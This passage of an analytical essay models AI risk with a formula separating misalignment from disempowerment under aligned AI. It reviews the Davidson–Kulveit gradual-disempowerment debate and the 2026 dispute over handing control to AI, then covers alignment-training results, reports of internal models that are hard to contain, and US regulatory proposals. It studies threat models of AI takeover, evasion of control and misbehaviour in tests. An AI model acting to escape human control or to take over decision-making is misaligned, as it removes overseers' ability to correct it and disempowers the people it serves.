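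| *b* | Total risk at first | Risk after solving alignment | Reduction from solving alignment | Reduction from halving *b* instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.4% | 2% | 85% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 47% | 18% |
| 30% | 33% | 30% | 9% | 32% |

Two people with the same view of misaligned AI could reasonably disagree about whether alignment is nearly the whole problem or a small part of it, depending on the value each gives *b*. Davidson and his critics mostly disagree about *b*. It matters less to someone as pessimistic as MIRI's researchers. If *m* is 90% and *a* is 95%, solving alignment removes about two thirds of the risk even when *b* is 30%.

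The three numbers also affect one another. Good advice from aligned AI might lower *b*, but perfectly obedient armies might raise it by making coups easier. If *b* were higher than *a*, solving alignment would increase the total risk. The value of *a* also depends partly on institutions. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, observes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and he thinks this is because the governments needed them. People might survive fairly serious misalignment if the economy still needed them, but the same misalignment could kill them if it didn't.

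Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Jan Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and does not handle conflicts between those wants egregiously badly. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI like this. He agrees with Davidson that it would require misalignment if "aligned" means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. An AI that faithfully served a company at the public's expense would count towards *m* under this more demanding definition, but towards *b* under Kulveit's. The danger to the public is the same either way, but Kulveit's definition makes it clear that better training of the company's AI would not remove it.

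### Who would own the wealth?

Davidson's main objection is that *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how most people might lose power, but not how everyone might. Kulveit, Duvenaud and a third co-author, David Krueger, replied in the comments under *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*.

Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages. But some people own shares, land and machines, and he argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income would go to human owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, people could make more copies of them until competition pushed their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, which would leave them nothing to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax the excess. He concludes that wealth would become very concentrated, but that humans would still own it.

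Kulveit answers that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson replies that this is already true, so he doesn't see why the state would matter more than before. The best answer, from someone writing on Kulveit's behalf, is that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If everybody lived on investments, they would all be in the pensioner's position.

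Kulveit also argues that people can own income in name without controlling it. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had much say in how their officials collected customs and could spend the money. The office collects taxes in the king's name, but he can't spend them as he likes.

As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that the government could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new government decision each year, which would make them harder to ignore than people on a yearly payment. A later government could still change the law or seize the funds.

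Davidson has the stronger argument about total disempowerment, because none of the replies explains convincingly why the richest owners would lose their property to AI that obeyed them. But his conclusion gives everyone else little reassurance.

### Who would shape what people want?

Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture because they choose what to watch and read. If AI exploited some people's weaknesses, those people would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

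Kulveit objects that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture can change what the customers demand. His example is anonymous Twitter accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan who need the money, that influence right-wing American debate. He says the accounts affect what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

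Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, whereas nobody owns the people behind those accounts. That is true, but owners often want attention more than they want their audience to do well. People already publish clickbait for money, an example given in the reply on Kulveit's behalf. A company that owned a million AI writers, all perfectly aligned with it, might do the same on a far larger scale.

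Another commenter gives a better reason for hope. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was often hostile to it, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make talent so cheap that people would no longer have to turn to their critics for good writing. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that might be enough to entertain people as well as the other 99% does. People could then choose content they agreed with. This assumes that they can find the 1%, which would depend on whoever ran the recommendation systems.

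### Whom would a government's AI serve?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose power if their AI were aligned. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen to them and act to prevent it.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how states and large companies work. The person officially in charge often serves the organisation more than they control it. A government's AI could serve the state as an institution, and officials might then just rubber-stamp the AI's decisions. Or it could serve a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into something like a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

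Davidson asks why the officials would not notice they were becoming irrelevant and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI aligned with the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Part of the answer may be that official purposes are vague. Suppose a welfare ministry told its AI to prevent poverty, cut fraud and stay within budget. The AI would have to resolve thousands of conflicts between these aims each day. A minister could change any one decision but might find it very hard to change the overall pattern.

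A government also has more than two options. It could train its AI to obey the law and answer to several bodies at once, an approach similar to Forethought's proposals for preventing coups.

### What the decline of kings shows

Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of formal power that no longer brings real power. Parliament's bills still need royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A future president might likewise sign whatever the AI systems prepared.

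One commenter objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688 after he also defied Parliament, and Louis XVI of France was executed in 1793. Later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to these three. On this reading, the decline of kings looks more like AI taking over a few countries and the rest then surrendering peacefully.

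Another part of the history fits Kulveit's argument better. Most of the best writers were not aristocrats, and some of them persuaded kings and nobles that ordinary people should have more say. A third commenter adds that medieval kings never had as much power as they claimed. Kings lasted because nobles needed someone to settle disputes, and kings lost this justification when they tried to rule alone.

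The example shows that an office can keep its ceremonies for centuries after losing its power, but not that the power can disappear without a fight or without the people in office noticing. Kings lost power to rivals who could raise armies and withhold taxes. AI that obeyed its owners would not fight for power of its own, so something else would have to take power away from people, as Parliament took it from kings. Kulveit suggests that competition between institutions could do this, but he can't point to a case in which competition alone deposed a king.

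### Could leaders agree to stop?

Even leaders who saw the danger would have to act together. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and truthful AI could help them reach agreements.

Krueger doubts that getting the technology right is the deciding factor, for two reasons. First, leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting AI take over their domain. If enough of them did, others would have to make similar bargains to stay competitive. Second, parties that cooperate have to divide the gains, and there is often no obviously fair way to do it. Duvenaud adds that leaders regularly choose bad advisers and ignore good ones, so better advice might not help.

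Davidson himself gives another reason when he tries to make the best case for the other side. Suppose two countries agree to limit their AI, and each wants its own system to check the other's. A proper check would require inspecting all the training data and code. Neither country will allow that until it has checked that the other's system won't send secrets home, so neither inspection can begin. Countries have solved simpler versions of this problem by inspecting one another's missiles, but missiles are much easier to count than the contents of a training run.

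Krueger's main objection is that safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI. People could then know how to align AI and still not do it, because whoever did would lose to competitors. In the formula, *m* could therefore stay high even after researchers had solved the technical problem. Getting everyone to use the solution is a separate task that depends on institutions.

Davidson found the case for gradual disempowerment more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks the outcome is not very likely. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans are disempowered anyway is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough and based on a couple of days' work.

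Even if he is right, *b* may not be small, because it also includes the risk of power concentration with aligned AI. If aligned AI brings a 1% chance that everyone loses power for good and a 10% chance that a few people gain permanent control, *b* is about 11%. With the earlier values of *m* and *a*, solving alignment would cut the total risk substantially, by 44%.

### Is handing control to aligned AI a loss or a gain?

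Davidson also questions the assumption that a handoff, in which people give AI the authority to make consequential decisions, would be bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that an aligned AI might be better in every respect, and that refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". He compares keeping humans in charge in that case to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

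The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people should hand off most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. The AI should also be able to change its values as it reflects on them, so that it does not lock in today's moral mistakes. But people who approved its values on the first day could not know what those values would be ten years later.

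The issue became a public dispute in autumn 2026. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry shared this view because they thought it inevitable, not because they all thought it good. On 18 November Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view rather than OpenAI's.

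A week later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited Dario Amodei's remark in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But it also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

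Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described handing governance to AI as "a terrible idea", but had mixed views about letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build.

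Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handoff from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. The companies compete for customers and political support, so the systems they build are better evidence of their intentions than their executives' comments about one another.

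Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful but hard to maintain. Supporters of a handoff often mention self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars crash less than human drivers. With a car, nearly everyone agrees on what counts as failure, and the passenger still chooses the destination, whereas a government has to decide which goals to pursue. But if AI designed every drug, wrote all the software and allocated the hospital beds, it would settle many questions of government without anyone having decided to let it govern.

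Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to handing control to AI even if it goes well. People might live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they could no longer decide, and it is unclear how most of humanity would have consented to this. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could establish that it was aligned.

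Handing control to an AI is safer if people can take it back. Suppose people who keep control have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an aligned AI would have a 99% chance, and a handoff to a misaligned AI always ends in catastrophe. A handoff is then the safer choice only if people are more than about 81% sure that the AI is aligned. If people could take back control from half of the misaligned systems, and would then have their original 80% chance, they would need to be only about 68% sure. People who value self-government for its own sake have a further reason to want a handoff to be reversible.

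Keeping the ability to take decisions back from AI could be difficult. According to a comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, preserving human institutions is necessary for this but probably not enough, because the institutions may wither if they have nothing to do. For example, a parliament could keep meeting for decades after its members had stopped understanding the budget.

The alternatives to a handoff also have problems. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes using AI to monitor other AI, so that people stay in control and aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. He thinks this would require limiting the rate of progress, but does not know a good way to do that. Mowshowitz concludes that AI companies reject a handoff without having a better plan. He knows of only one less bad alternative, which is not to build superintelligence.

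Handing particular tasks to AI is probably a gain if people can check the results and reverse the decision. Permanently handing over government would by definition be permanent disempowerment, even if the AI were kind. On Greaves's measure, it might still be better than the future people would have made for themselves, but nobody yet has a test that could justify risking everything on it.

### How well alignment training works

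Researchers have made uneven progress. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. One obvious method, training a model on situations like those in a test of its behaviour, improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked better. Although the training was about other people's dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This suggests that some training can teach more than a list of correct answers. The one-try problem requires this because developers can't rehearse the situation that matters most.

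However, a score of about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas does not show that a system able to overpower its makers would behave reliably. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment carries more weight because Anthropic has good reason to want the training to work.

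*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

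Castro says there were more than two dozen sources. That is too many to dismiss as one disgruntled employee, but the number doesn't show what share of the staff agrees with them. Without published test results, outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were. The report is still a reason not to set *m* close to zero. A model that nobody outside a company can use may also give that company's leaders the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

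### What US rules and proposals would cover

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports its first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

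Congress was also considering three major proposals in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | Distinctive features | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary safety teams, outside auditors and standards for internal controls | How AI companies manage their models |
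| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Models |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Models and the incentives of the companies that build them |

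The only institutions these measures deal with are AI companies. They would mainly lower *m* and *a*, by catching misaligned models or keeping them away from places where they could do great harm. Approval before release would do less about models that a company uses only internally, and the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could help most with those. None of the measures' main provisions deals with who receives the income from AI, whom a government's own AI obeys, or whether a tax office could still work without AI.

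Limiting the growth of AI capabilities could help indirectly by giving courts, schools and legislatures more time to adapt. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would only take effect 18 months after it passed. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every three to four months, by then they would be able to complete tasks more than 20 times as long as they could when the law passed.

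Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence should go, with safeguards in place before each step, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. That proposal also concerns the models, and the wider problem of institutions is still mostly a research question. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the August post that launched his team's blog, Ball (2026) asks how free societies should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency. He opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who want power. Madison's answer was to divide power among people who could each resist the others. With AI, that would work only if they could still resist each other when most of the officials and soldiers were machines.
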